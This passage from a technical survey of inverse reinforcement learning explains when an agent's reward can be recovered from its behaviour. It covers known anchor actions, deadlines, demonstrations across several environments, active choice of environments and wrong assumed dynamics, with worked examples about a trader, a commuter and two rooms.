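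Zhang and colleagues explain the same pattern of results differently. Algorithms that learn from old data can correct for the change in policy by weighting each action by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, and these weights make the updates noisier. Standard SAC does not use such weights, so the argument does not apply to it directly. The earlier paper also tried TD3, an algorithm that reuses old data but has no entropy bonus, which could have helped to distinguish the two explanations. The test was inconclusive because vanishing gradients prevented TD3 from imitating the demonstrator.

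The five successful transfers conflict with Gleave and colleagues' finding that new policies trained on finished AIRL rewards fail. The successes do not seem to depend on exactly when training stopped, since rewards saved at six points late in training all worked well. The two groups used different code and training settings, and their experiments don't show which difference was responsible for the conflict. Both sets of results are compatible with the theorem, which specifies the reward at the training optimum but not how close a particular run will get to it.

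## Can an action-dependent reward be recovered from one environment?

An observer can recover an action-dependent reward from a single environment, but only with information that the behaviour doesn't provide. A soft-optimal policy leaves one number in the reward undetermined for each state. The state-only assumption behind AIRL determines these numbers, but it rules out rewards that depend on the action. Other assumptions can determine them without this restriction, and the most common is that the observer already knows the reward of one action in each state.

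### One action with a known reward

Geng and colleagues call this action the anchor. It is usually the option of doing nothing, which they assume has zero reward. Their method, PQR, estimates the policy, the Q-function and the reward, in that order, and works with stochastic dynamics.

For example, a trader decides each year whether to run a shop. A trader without a shop gets 0 for staying out and -1 for opening one, because opening costs 2 and the first year's profit is 1. A trader with a shop gets 1 for keeping it and 1 for closing it and selling the fittings. The choice determines whether the trader has a shop the following year. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a temperature of 1, a soft-optimal trader opens a shop 64% of the time when without one and keeps it 83% of the time when already running one. The anchor action a₀ is to run no shop. Suppose the observer knows the reward for this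 action, g(s), which is 0 without a shop and 1 with one.

PQR then takes four steps:

1. Estimate the policy π from the demonstrations. Geng and colleagues use AIRL for this, without its shaping term.
2. Find the Q-value of the anchor action. For a soft-optimal agent, V(s) = Q(s,a₀) - λ log π(a₀|s), so Q(s,a₀) = g(s) + γE[Q(s',a₀) - λ log π(a₀|s')], where s' is the state that follows a₀.
3. Find the other Q-values from the action probabilities: Q(s,a) = Q(s,a₀) + λ[log π(a|s) - log π(a₀|s)].
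4. Subtract the discounted future: r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - γE[V(s')].

The second step is much easier than ordinary planning because it involves only one action. A trader without a shop stays out with probability 0.36, and -log 0.36 = 1.02. The Q-value of staying out therefore satisfies Q = 0 + 0.9(Q + 1.02), which gives 9.14. Closing a shop is worth 1 more, or 10.14. The third step gives Q-values of 9.71 for opening a shop and 11.71 for keeping one. Having a shop next year is worth 11.90, or 10.71 after discounting. Subtracting 10.71 from both Q-values leaves the true rewards, -1 for opening and 1 for keeping.

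Geng and colleagues prove that PQR recovers the true reward if the anchor's reward, the policy and the transition probabilities are all exact. The equation in the second step has only one solution, for the same reason that the soft-optimal equations do, and the other steps are arithmetic.

If the observer doesn't know the transition probabilities, neural networks estimate the averages over next states, and errors in the estimated policy then matter more. If every estimated log-probability is within ε of the truth, these errors add at most 2λε/(1 - γ) to the average error in the reward, or 20ε when γ = 0.9 and λ = 1. The log-probability of the anchor action is hard to estimate when demonstrators rarely take it, so Geng and colleagues suggest setting a lower limit on the estimated probabilities.

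### Simulated agents and airlines

Geng and colleagues first tested PQR on simulated agents with five actions and states described by 5 to 40 numbers. They recorded 50,000 steps of soft-optimal behaviour, with a reward of zero for one action. PQR recovered the rewards more accurately than AIRL and two other methods, one that assumes a linear reward and one they label MaxEnt IRL. MaxEnt IRL was the least accurate, but their version treats Q as the reward, so this result is not evidence against the original method, which is based on whole paths. The comparison also favoured PQR because the simulated data satisfied its assumption but not AIRL's.

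They then reversed this advantage by making the reward depend only on the state. They treated a randomly chosen action as the anchor, and AIRL did best.

PQR also needs the discount factor and temperature. When the agents ignored the future but PQR assumed γ = 0.9, treating Q as the reward was more accurate than PQR, since the two are the same for such agents. Assuming a temperature of 1 when it was really 0.1 also increased the error considerably. If the anchor has a reward of zero, however, the wrong temperature only scales all the estimated rewards by the same factor, which does not affect comparisons between actions.

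Geng and colleagues tested PQR on real data about which routes airlines choose to fly. They studied 11 airlines and the 1,770 possible pairs among 60 American metropolitan areas, and assumed that an airline earns nothing from a route it does not enter. They trained on data from 2013 and 2014. For American Airlines, the five routes with the highest estimated rewards all involved Dallas, its largest hub. PQR predicted decisions in January 2015 better than the linear method.

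Geng and colleagues then raised the number of competitors on each route from five to nine. Most airlines became less likely to enter, but American became more likely to. They suspect that hidden factors attract both American and its competitors to the same routes. In any case, this exercise is weak evidence about transfer to new dynamics, because the number of competitors is one of the state variables and the fitted policy could have predicted the effect without any reward.

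### What economists know about wrong reference rewards

Economists have long relied on reference actions in dynamic discrete choice models, which describe people or firms that make a sequence of choices. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) summarises the early work. John Rust's 1987 method solved the agent's decision problem for each candidate reward and kept the reward that made the observed choices most probable. In 1993, Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller avoided this by working from the choice probabilities, and PQR's third step uses the same idea. Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar showed in 2002 that choice probabilities cannot separate the discount factor from the rewards without restrictions on preferences.

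Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, write the remaining ambiguity in terms of the reference action. For a temperature of 1, their formula is

r_a = log π_a + (I - γT_a)(I - γT₀)⁻¹(r₀ - log π₀).

Here r_a lists the rewards of action a in every state, π_a lists its probabilities, and T_a contains its state-to-state transition probabilities. The subscript 0 marks the reference action. Cao and colleagues found the same family of rewards, but expressed it with unknown values v instead of the unknown rewards r₀. Any choice of r₀ fits the behaviour perfectly. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2018) notes that data cannot refute the usual choice, r₀ = 0, without further restrictions.

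Suppose the observer forgets the resale value of the fittings and sets the reward for closing a shop to 0. PQR then returns -0.1 for opening a shop and 0.9 for keeping one. These rewards reproduce the trader's behaviour exactly, but they imply that opening costs 1 instead of 2. This is equivalent to shaping the true reward with a potential of 1 for having a shop.

Economists call a prediction about behaviour after some change a counterfactual. Kalouptsidi and colleagues worked out which counterfactuals are the same for every r₀. The table gives their general results and the share of traders without a shop who open one.

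| Change | Same prediction for every r₀? | Actual share | Predicted with the wrong r₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 64% | 64% |
| A fixed subsidy of 1 for opening | Yes | 71% | 71% |
| Opening costs halve | Only in special cases | 71% | 67% |
| Floods destroy half of open shops each year | Not in general | 42% | 55% |

A fixed subsidy adds the same amount to the true and learned rewards, so they still differ only by a shaping term that cancels. Halving the cost lowers the true cost by 1 but the learned cost by only 0.5. With the floods, the shaping term no longer cancels, because the learned reward is still based on an open shop surviving to the next year.

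Removing an action is also generally safe, but it is usually not safe to give one group another group's rewards, for example to predict how minority workers would behave with white workers' preferences. Welfare is even harder to predict, because we can know how people will behave without knowing how much they gain or lose.

In Paul Scott's 2013 model of American farmland, landowners decide each year whether to plant crops, and changing a field's use is costly. Data on their choices did not determine all these costs, so Scott set some to zero. Kalouptsidi and colleagues later added farmland resale prices as a measure of the value function, which the choices alone do not determine, and their estimates rejected Scott's zeros. The original and corrected models still predicted the same long-run response to higher crop returns. But they predicted different responses to a fertiliser tax that raises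 the cost of replanting, and these could even have opposite signs. Fitting past behaviour, and even correctly predicting the effect of one policy, is therefore weak evidence that a reference reward is right.

Further assumptions can help. For example, economists often specify how profits depend on prices instead of estimating a separate reward for every state. Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that, with such restrictions, most published predictions about changes in the volatility or average level of market conditions do not depend on r₀. This holds only if the restrictions are correct.

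A wrong reference reward does more harm when firms compete. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization*, a 2021 survey, explains that when firms respond to one another, data do not determine the effect of even a fixed subsidy. A subsidy to one firm changes its behaviour, which is part of its rivals' environment. Airlines compete like this, so if the true reward for staying off a route is not zero, PQR's rewards could give wrong predictions about subsidies as well as about new dynamics.

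Some researchers fix r₀ for convenience, without knowing its value. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) treats this anchor as one case of a broader rule, which sets the average reward in each state under some chosen policy. Another case makes the rewards of all actions in a state add up to zero. It always selects a single reward function, but the wrong one for the trader, whose true rewards add up to -1 without a shop and 2 with one. *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality* (2026) argues that if a prediction changes with such a choice, the data do not determine it, although economists often report such predictions as if the data did. Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, in *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, study how much can be learned about an outcome when the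 data do not determine it exactly.

Recent work has also made it easier to use an anchored reward in a new environment. The simplest approach estimates the reward and then plans with it, so errors in the estimate carry over into the new plan. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, solve the equations for both environments together, which cancels the leading effect of errors in the first environment's equations. Tests in a simulator of sepsis treatment agreed with their theory. But both approaches estimate the same anchored reward, so neither corrects a wrong anchor.

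### A task with a deadline

A deadline can supply the missing information instead. Suppose the demonstrator acts for T steps, the reward r(s,a) is the same at each step, and the observer knows the final reward g(s) for ending in each state. On the last step,

r(s,a) = v(s) + λ log π(a|s) - γE[g(s')],

where v(s), the value of having one step left, is the only unknown. The same rewards also explain the choices on earlier steps, when more of the future remains. The way behaviour changes as the deadline approaches can therefore reveal v.

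Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021) studied deterministic dynamics in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Under these dynamics, the log-probability of a path equals its total reward minus a constant, so the difference in log-probability between two paths from the same start equals the difference in their total rewards. To recover the rewards of single steps, the observer needs paths that combine the steps in sufficiently different ways.

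An example from Cao and colleagues has three states. The agent starts in A and can go to B or C. From B it can only go to A, and from C only to B. Suppose there is no discounting, the final reward is zero and the temperature is 1. With five steps, there are five possible paths:

| Path | A to B | A to C | B to A | C to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A B A B A B | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| A B A B A C | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
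| A B A C B A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| A C B A B A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| A C B A C B | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

ABABAB and ABABAC differ only in their last step, so the log of the ratio of their probabilities is the reward for A to B minus the reward for A to C. Comparing ABABAC with ABACBA gives the difference between the rewards for A to B and C to B. Comparing ABACBA with ACBACB then gives the reward for B to A relative to the others, so the observer knows all four rewards up to a constant. Paths of only four steps provide two of the three independent comparisons needed.

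The table can also be used to check the assumptions, which imply that ABACBA and ACBABA are equally probable because they contain the same steps in a different order. If they are not, the reward may have changed over time, or the agent may discount the future.

Cao and colleagues' Theorem 4 extends the result to random dynamics and any known final reward, under two conditions. First, the agent must have some chance of being in each state when it makes its last choice. Second, there must be as many action sequences with linearly independent lists of expected discounted visits as there are states. If the first condition holds, the second is necessary as well as sufficient.

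In the example, the agent can return to A in two steps or in three. Because these numbers have no common factor, Cao and colleagues' general proof guarantees success for every deadline of at least seven steps, though five steps are enough here. The agent on the chessboard grid fails the first condition because it can only be on squares of one colour at each step.

Random transitions can also make it impossible to recover the reward. In a counterexample from Kim and colleagues, every action leads to a uniformly random state, so the agent behaves the same way whether or not one state is worth 10 more than the others.

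The deadline helps only if the observer knows the final reward. Suppose the demonstrator gets 1 for finishing in C, but the observer assumes zero. The inferred reward is then 1 too high for moving from A to C and 1 too low for moving from C to B. These errors cancel on any path that passes through C, and a path that ends in C keeps the extra 1, which makes up for the missing final reward. The inferred reward therefore fits the behaviour perfectly for every deadline. In general, this mistake adds potential-based shaping to the reward, with the missing final reward as the potential. If the environment changes so that the action that led from A to C leads to B instead, an agent with the inferred reward still gets the extra 1 for choosing it. Using the deadline replaces an assumption about one action with an assumption about the final reward, and behaviour in the old environment cannot confirm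 either.

The observer also needs more data, because estimating a separate policy for each step takes many complete runs. If the agent discounts the future, its behaviour far from the deadline hardly changes from step to step, so most of the information comes from the last few steps.

### Rewards that change in a simple way

Sometimes the reward changes during a task. For example, an animal may explore until it becomes thirsty, look for water and then return home. If the reward can differ at each of T steps and there are n states, the policy leaves Tn numbers undetermined. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, choose the simplest reward sequence that fits.

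One version looks for the sequence of rewards with the fewest changes. The algorithm works backwards from the deadline, extending each interval for as long as a single reward can explain the behaviour in it, then starting a new one. Shehab and colleagues prove that this procedure finds the smallest possible number of changes. It does not always find the true rewards, because several rewards may fit a short interval. The algorithm picks any one of them, and this choice sets the final values for the preceding interval, so an error can spread backwards through the task.

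They tested this version on a windy grid of 25 squares over 50 time steps, with a reward that changed five times. Given the exact policy, the algorithm found all five changes at the right times. It did equally well with 8 million simulated trajectories, but found only 3.5 changes on average with 1 million and 1.1 with 200,000. With less data, a simpler reward sequence was consistent with the estimated policy.

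The other version assumes that the reward at every step is a weighted sum of the same few features, such as being at home or at the water, and that only the weights change. A table of the rewards with one column for each time step therefore has a low rank. Minimising the rank directly is hard, so Shehab and colleagues minimise the sum of the table's singular values, which is a convex problem.

This second version also transferred to new dynamics. Shehab and colleagues learned rewards from the exact policy on an open grid, then used them to compute policies for a grid with barriers and for one with "sticky" squares, where each action has an 80% chance of leaving the agent in place. The table shows how well each policy predicted trajectories from an agent with the true reward. Scores closer to zero are better.

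| Policy | Grid with barriers | Grid with sticky squares |
|---|---|---|
| Computed from the true reward | -1.2495 | -1.2223 |
| Computed from the low-rank reward | -1.2516 | -1.2438 |
| Copied from the open grid | -1.2851 | -1.3021 |
| Computed from an earlier method's changing reward | -1.3546 | -1.2778 |
| Computed from a constant MaxEnt IRL reward | -1.3236 | -1.3279 |

The low-rank reward closed 94% of the gap between the copied policy and the best possible one on the grid with barriers, and 73% on the grid with sticky squares. The constant MaxEnt IRL reward did worse than the copied policy on both grids, even though Shehab and colleagues gave that method the true features. This was partly because the true reward changed over time, which a constant reward cannot represent. The test also suited the low-rank method, since the true reward was a combination of two features and the final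 reward was zero, as the method assumes.

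## What do demonstrations in several environments add?

An observer who sees the same demonstrator in a second environment can often recover the reward without knowing an anchor action or a final reward. Each environment has its own set of rewards that explain the behaviour there equally well. The true reward belongs to all of these sets, which often have little else in common.

For example, assume that the commuter's reward depends only on the state. Let c be the reward of a clear bridge and j the reward of a jam, both measured relative to the ring road. Before the roadworks, the 65/35 split shows that

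0.9c + 0.1j = 0.7.

Every point on this line fits, including the entangled reward c = j = 0.7. After the roadworks raise the chance of a jam to six in ten, the commuter takes the bridge on 33% of mornings, which shows that

0.4c + 0.6j = -0.8.

The two lines cross only at c = 1 and j = -2. If the ring road has reward -2, a clear bridge has -1 and a jam has -4, which are the true values. The entangled reward fails when traffic changes, but the change also gives the observer the data to correct it.

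### When two environments are enough

Cao and colleagues prove a general version for soft-optimal agents and rewards of the form r(s,a). In each environment, the rewards that fit depend on an unknown value function v. If the same reward explains the policies π₁ and π₂ in two environments, the formulas for the two must agree for every state and action. With a temperature of 1, this means

log π₁(a|s) + v₁(s) - γ₁E₁[v₁(s')] = log π₂(a|s) + v₂(s) - γ₂E₂[v₂(s')],

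where E₁ and E₂ are averages over next states under each environment's dynamics. The observer knows everything in these equations except v₁ and v₂. More than one reward can fit only if there are changes w₁ and w₂ to the value functions that alter the reward identically:

w₁(s) - γ₁E₁[w₁(s')] = w₂(s) - γ₂E₂[w₂(s')] for every s and a.

Constant functions can always satisfy this. Cao and colleagues call a pair of environments value-distinguishing if every solution includes at least one constant function. Their Theorem 2 states that for such a pair, either no single reward explains both policies or the policies determine the reward up to a constant.

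In the two-room example, moving carries a penalty of 0.5 and γ = 0.9. Suppose the observer also watches the demonstrator when the door locks behind anyone who leaves A. An agent in B then stays there whatever it does, but trying the door still carries the 0.5 penalty. The table lists the rewards that fit the demonstrations in each environment, where d and e can be any numbers. Setting the reward for staying in B to zero throughout removes the harmless constant.

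| Step | True reward | Fits when the door stays open | Fits when the door locks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 1 | 1 + 0.1d | 1 + 0.1e |
| Leave A | 0.5 | 0.5 + d | 0.5 + e |
| Stay in B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Try to leave B | -0.5 | -0.5 - 0.9d | -0.5 |

The last row agrees only if d = 0, and the second row then requires e = 0, so only the true reward fits both environments.

The observer can also find this reward directly. When the door is locked, both actions in B lead to the same place, so the demonstrator's preference between them depends only on their immediate rewards. The demonstrator tries the door on 37.8% of steps and stays put on 62.2%. The log of this ratio is -0.5, so the reward for trying the door is 0.5 lower than for staying put. When the door is open, the log-ratio for moving to A is 0.63. This equals -0.5 plus 0.9 times the difference in value between the rooms, which is therefore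 1.25. The formula for fitting rewards then gives the other values.

One observation remains as a check. The recovered reward implies that the demonstrator stays in A on 99.5% of steps when the door locks. If it leaves much more often, either it wanted different things in the two environments or it is not soft-optimal.

### Demonstrators with different patience

Two demonstrators in the same environment can also reveal the reward if they discount the future differently. Cao and colleagues tested this on their randomly generated problem with 10 states and 5 actions, where a single policy had left the reward undetermined. The original agent had a discount factor of 0.95, and they added the policy of a second agent with a discount factor of 0.25. With both policies, their algorithm recovered the true reward up to a constant from all six starting points. The remaining numerical error was about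 a tenth as large as the error with one policy.

The impatient agent helps because its choices depend mostly on immediate rewards. At a discount factor of zero, its log-probabilities would directly give the differences in reward between actions in each state. Cao and colleagues also prove that two discount factors always suffice in a class of one-dimensional control problems with linear dynamics, Gaussian noise and a quadratic reward.

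*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano et al., 2022) shows that observing a second expert who differs only in patience determines the reward exactly when a single expert's policy would be enough to determine a reward that depends only on the state. The commuter's choice between the bridge and the ring road fails that condition, so watching a more patient commuter would not reveal how bad a jam is.

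An agent's patience is also harder to observe than a change in the environment such as roadworks. The theorem assumes that the observer knows both agents' discount factors, which economists have found hard to separate from preferences. It also assumes that the two agents have the same reward, but people who differ in patience may differ in other ways too.

### A test for whether the data are enough

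The value-distinguishing condition is awkward to check because it refers to every possible pair of functions. Rolland and colleagues replace it with a test on a single matrix. For each action a, they place two tables side by side,

[I - γ₁T₁(a)   I - γ₂T₂(a)],

and stack the results for all actions. Here T₁(a) and T₂(a) contain the state-to-state probabilities for action a in the two environments. With n states, the matrix has 2n columns, one for each unknown value. The two policies determine the reward up to a constant if and only if the rank of the matrix is 2n - 1. In the two rooms, the matrix has four columns and a rank of 3, as required.

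Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random problems with 18 states and 5 actions, and all of them had the required rank of 35. The test also succeeded on a 100-square grid where the agent moved to a random neighbouring square with probability 0.4 in one environment and 0.2 in the other, so a modest difference in noise was enough in principle. These experiments checked the algebra but did not measure how much data an observer needs, because the observer had the demonstrators' optimal policies.

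If the observer has to estimate the transition probabilities, the estimated matrix can pass the test when the true one fails, because small random errors usually raise a matrix's rank. Rolland and colleagues therefore use the second-smallest singular value of the estimated matrix. If each estimated transition table is within ε of the true one, the true matrix passes the test whenever this singular value exceeds ε√(2k) times the larger discount factor, where k is the number of actions. With five actions and a discount factor of 0.9, the threshold is about 2.85ε.

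Some ambiguity remains no matter how many environments are used. Suppose the commuter's state includes the weather, which no action can affect. Adding 5 to every reward on sunny days never changes a choice, whatever the traffic or the climate. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is never identifiable when part of the state evolves independently of the actions and of the rest of the state. Economic models often include such variables, for example customer demand or share prices. But the ambiguity about sunny days is harmless as long as the commuter can't control the weather.

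They therefore also study the weaker requirement that every reward that fits the observed environments gives the right policy in a particular new one. This holds exactly when a demonstrator in the new environment would not narrow the set of fitting rewards further. It can be tested by checking whether adding the new environment to the matrix raises its rank by exactly n.

In a grid with four possible wind directions, demonstrations under four wind distributions were enough to predict behaviour under any other distribution, even though they did not determine the reward. Rolland and colleagues conjecture that the number needed depends on how many values the wind can take.

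They found something similar in a model of a firm that chooses how much to invest. The state combines 20 levels of capital with 20 levels of productivity, which the firm cannot influence. Two demonstrators who faced different amounts of random variation in productivity gave a matrix of rank 552, short of the 799 needed. Even so, the fitted reward correctly predicted behaviour when the variation was 15 times the larger of the two amounts. When the observer also knew that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and investment, the two policies determined it exactly.

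### How different the environments need to be

The rank test gives a yes or no answer, but with finite data the size of the difference matters too. If the chance of a jam had risen from 10% to only 11%, the commuter's two lines would still cross at one point, but they would be almost parallel, so a small error in the measured split would move that point a long way. If the old split is known exactly, measuring the gap between a clear bridge and a jam, which is really 3, with a standard error of 1 takes about 22 mornings after the roadworks. It would take about 54,000 if jams rose only to 11%. Cao and colleagues note that, in general, the accuracy of the recovered reward depends on how well conditioned the equations are.

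Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour developed a geometric measure of this in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024). The changes to a reward that leave behaviour the same in one environment form a subspace, such as a line or a plane through the origin. Any two environments share the direction that adds the same constant to every reward, so the smallest angle between their subspaces is zero. The second angle measures how close the subspaces come to sharing another direction.

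In the two rooms, the angle between the environment with the open door and the one with the locking door is 32°. If the floor revolves instead, so that standing still carries the agent to the other room and walking keeps it in place, the angle is 84°. If the door out of B sticks on one attempt in a hundred, the angle is 0.2°. All three pairs pass the rank test, but the third would need far more data.

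According to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026), demonstrations in both environments yield a reward that transfers to arbitrary dynamics if the second angle is large enough. If even the largest angle is small, a reward learned in one environment already works well in the other. Similar environments therefore reveal little about the reward, but an observer who only needs to move between them does not need the missing information. An observer who has seen the open door and the sticking door would have trouble only if something larger changed, such as the floor starting to revolve.

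Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved in 2026 that the squared error in the weights shrinks as 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. Doubling the number of demonstrations therefore roughly halves the value lost by acting on the learned reward, but only in the environment where the observer collected them.

Hao and colleagues give a guarantee for transfer to a particular new environment using one set of expert demonstrations and recordings of state transitions from the new environment. The recordings need not come from an expert or include rewards. The two environments may differ in dynamics, discount factor and temperature. The anchor they assume replaces demonstrations from a second expert.

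Their guarantee also requires the old data to cover the situations that the best policy leads to in the new environment. They give the example of a car that has to drive in a city after learning from drivers recorded on a closed test track. If a manoeuvre common in the city almost never appears in the track data, the bound becomes very loose, and if it never appears, the guarantee does not apply.

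### Choosing which environments to request

Changing the environment often takes less effort than collecting another demonstration. A robotics lab can quickly change the weight of an object, but a skilled operator has to perform each demonstration. It therefore makes sense to choose the environments carefully.

Amin and Singh studied this idea in 2016 and developed it further with Jiang in 2017. They assumed that the demonstrator is strictly optimal, that the reward depends only on the state, and that each environment reveals the whole policy. Under these assumptions, an observer who chooses the environments well can determine the reward up to an additive constant and a positive multiplier. In 2024, Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis proposed choosing the environment where the current reward estimate is likely to perform worst. They found that rewards learned this way transferred better than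 those learned in randomly chosen environments, but did not prove how many demonstrations the method needs.

Villin and colleagues provide such a proof. The observer has a fixed list of environments in which the demonstrator has the same reward, a weighted sum of known features. In each round, the observer picks an environment and receives one or more demonstrations from it. The observer aims to minimise the largest loss in any listed environment, where the loss is the true value an agent gives up by planning with the learned reward.

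For each environment P, they compute an information matrix,

H_P = (1/λ) E[A(τ)A(τ)ᵀ],

where A(τ) adds up the advantages of the actions along a path, calculated separately for each feature. The matrix measures how strongly behaviour in P would respond to a change in the weights. It is zero in directions that leave behaviour the same, such as those produced by potential shaping. Let H_k be the sum of these matrices over the k rounds so far. The next environment is the one with the largest value of

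g_k(P) = the largest eigenvalue of H_k^(-1/2) H_P H_k^(-1/2).

This compares what a new demonstration would reveal with what the observer already knows, in the direction where the ratio of the new information to the old is greatest. For example, suppose the observer has 100 units of information about how much a driver values speed and 1 unit about comfort. An environment that would add 10 units about speed has a ratio of 0.1. One that would add only half a unit about comfort has a ratio of 0.5, so the observer chooses the second environment.

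The matrices depend on the true reward, which the observer doesn't know, so the method uses the current estimate instead. Because early estimates are unreliable, it first cycles through the environments as a warm-up. When fitting the reward, it ignores the directions that each environment can't reveal, because noise in the data could otherwise push the estimate along them.

### The error that remains

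After n rounds of m demonstrations each, the loss in every listed environment is with high probability at most

d⋆ d_U / (nm),

up to constant and logarithmic factors. Here d_U is the number of independent directions of the reward that the environments reveal between them. The effective dimension d⋆ equals λd_U when the dynamics and the starting state are deterministic, and can be larger when chance makes the trajectories noisier. The result requires the warm-up to take no more than half of the rounds. It also limits m, because a very large number of demonstrations in one environment can't replace a few in another.

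The number of environments on the list affects the length of the warm-up but not this rate. For rotation, the same analysis gives a bound with the number of environments in place of d_U. With 1,000 environments and 20 directions to learn, that bound is 50 times as large. Both are upper bounds, so rotation may do better than its bound.

For an environment not on the list, the bound has a second term, proportional to g_⊥(P)B². Here g_⊥(P) measures how strongly behaviour in P depends on directions that no listed environment reveals, and B is the largest size the weights can have. More demonstrations from the listed environments don't reduce this term. In the two rooms, an observer who sees only the open door can't learn d even from unlimited data, and could make a large error when the door starts to lock. To remove the error, the observer has to add a sufficiently different environment to the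 list or make an assumption that settles d.

Villin and colleagues assume that the observer knows the demonstrator's temperature. A wrong temperature adds another permanent error, which is at most proportional to the square of the relative mismatch.

### Mazes and random environments

Villin and colleagues tested the method on sets of 100 mazes with 49 squares each. The walls differed between mazes, but the starting square and the values of three goals stayed the same. A version without the warm-up needed only 20 demonstrations to reach the worst-case loss that rotation reached with 100. The version with a warm-up caught up after about 60. The proof covers only the version with a warm-up, so the version that did best has no guarantee. They suggest that the selection rule may not need a warm-up because it starts with directions that the data don't yet cover.

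The rule often picked unsolvable mazes. When walls cut off every goal in an otherwise open maze, the demonstrator wanders at random, which shows that all the ordinary squares have the same reward. An observer who discarded failed runs would lose this information. Choosing all the mazes before seeing any behaviour worked less well than rotation.

The other tests used randomly generated environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Villin and colleagues searched for sets of ten training environments with particular angles between them. If all ten revealed the same information, the choice of environment made no difference. They also built sets whose members were all about equally different, and uneven sets, where some members differed from the rest much more than others did. After 100 demonstrations, they evaluated each method on 1,000 new environments. The table shows the worst-case loss, multiplied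 by 100. RIME is an imitation method that trains a single policy on demonstrations from several environments.

| Method | Evenly different training set | Uneven training set |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen environments, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Chosen environments after a warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Rotation | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Buening and colleagues' method | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| RIME | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| Behavioural cloning, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
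| IRL, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| GAIL, one environment | 26.62 | 96.06 |

With the evenly different set, almost all of the improvement came from using several environments, and choosing them carefully made the loss only 9% lower than rotating through them did. With the uneven set, careful choice reduced the loss by about a third, and the rule mostly chose the most isolated environment and those most similar to the rest.

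All these problems are small enough to solve exactly. Villin and colleagues leave larger ones, such as robots with continuous states, to future work.

### Why copying beat a learned reward

IRL from one environment did worse than behavioural cloning on both training sets. On the uneven set, its loss was 24.4, compared with 20.0 for cloning. The usual argument for IRL implies the opposite result. Villin and colleagues attribute IRL's poor results to the directions that one environment can't reveal, but they don't explain why cloning did better.

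A likely reason is that both methods choose from the same set of tied rewards, since copying the policy amounts to planning with log π. Data from one environment give no reason to think that the reward an IRL algorithm returns is closer to the true reward than log π is.

Planning can also make an error worse. If a tied reward overstates the value of some state, the mistake doesn't show in behavior under the old dynamics, but under new dynamics an agent planning with that reward may go out of its way to reach the state. A copied policy doesn't look ahead, so it can't act on such errors. After the roadworks, for example, planning with the jam-lover's reward predicts the commuter's route less accurately than the copied policy does.

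The measure may also have favoured cloning, since it records only the loss in the worst of 1,000 environments. IRL could have a lower average loss and still do very badly in one of them. IRL with varied data had the lowest losses in the table, but the results show that a learned reward can transfer less well than a copied policy when all the demonstrations come from one environment.

### Acting on a reward that is still ambiguous

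Sometimes no second environment is available, and the observer has to act on a set of tied rewards. Suppose the observer saw the commuter only before the roadworks, and knows that the ring road has a reward of -2 and that all rewards lie between -5 and 0. A jam could then have any reward in that range, and each choice fixes the reward of a clear bridge at a value between -1.44 and -0.89. The predicted share of mornings on the bridge after the roadworks ranges from 23% to 78%, depending on which of these rewards the observer picks.

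For this situation, *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proposes planning with the centroid, or average, of a bounded set of rewards that fit the demonstrations. For the commuter, the centroid is -1.17 for a clear bridge and -2.5 for a jam, which gives a predicted share of 51%. This is 18 percentage points too high, but a reward chosen arbitrarily from the set could give a share 45 points too high.

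If the observer has to choose a route for the commuter, the best choice also depends on how it weighs the risks. The ring road is worth -1.8 after discounting, and the bridge between -3.02 and -0.52. An observer who wants to avoid the worst outcome always takes the ring road, but gives up 1.28 per trip if the commuter doesn't mind jams. Taking the bridge 51% of the time limits the expected loss to 0.62 per trip compared with the better route, whichever reward is true.

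These answers depend on the assumed range from -5 to 0, which the old demonstrations can't confirm. A wider range would allow larger losses. The observer would learn more about how much the commuter dislikes jams from about a month of watching during the roadworks than from any amount of additional data from before the roadworks.

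## What if the assumed dynamics are wrong?

An observer needs transition probabilities to infer a reward from behaviour. If these probabilities are wrong, the dynamics affect the learned reward in a third way. Using the correct likelihood, which treats chance events as outside the agent's control, doesn't prevent this error, and neither does an assumption that chooses among rewards that explain the behaviour equally well.

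### How the error reaches the reward

For a soft-optimal demonstrator, the reward is the Q-value minus the discounted future:

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - γ Σ T(s'|s,a) V(s').

Suppose the observer knows Q and V exactly but uses the wrong probabilities T̂. Subtracting the true reward from the learned one leaves

r̂(s,a) - r(s,a) = γ Σ [T(s'|s,a) - T̂(s'|s,a)] V(s').

The error in the reward is γ times the error in the expected value of the next state.

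Before the roadworks, the bridge jams on one morning in ten, and the commuter takes it on 65% of mornings. An observer who thinks it jams on three mornings in ten expects the next state to be worth -1.9 on average, when the true average is -1.3. To explain why the commuter still takes the bridge so often, the observer assigns that choice a reward of 0.9 × (-1.3 + 1.9) = 0.54, when the true reward is zero. The fit doesn't reveal the error, because this reward reproduces the 65% exactly under the observer's model. When the roadworks start and the observer learns the new odds correctly, the observer predicts that the commuter will take the bridge on 46% of mornings, but the actual share is 33%.

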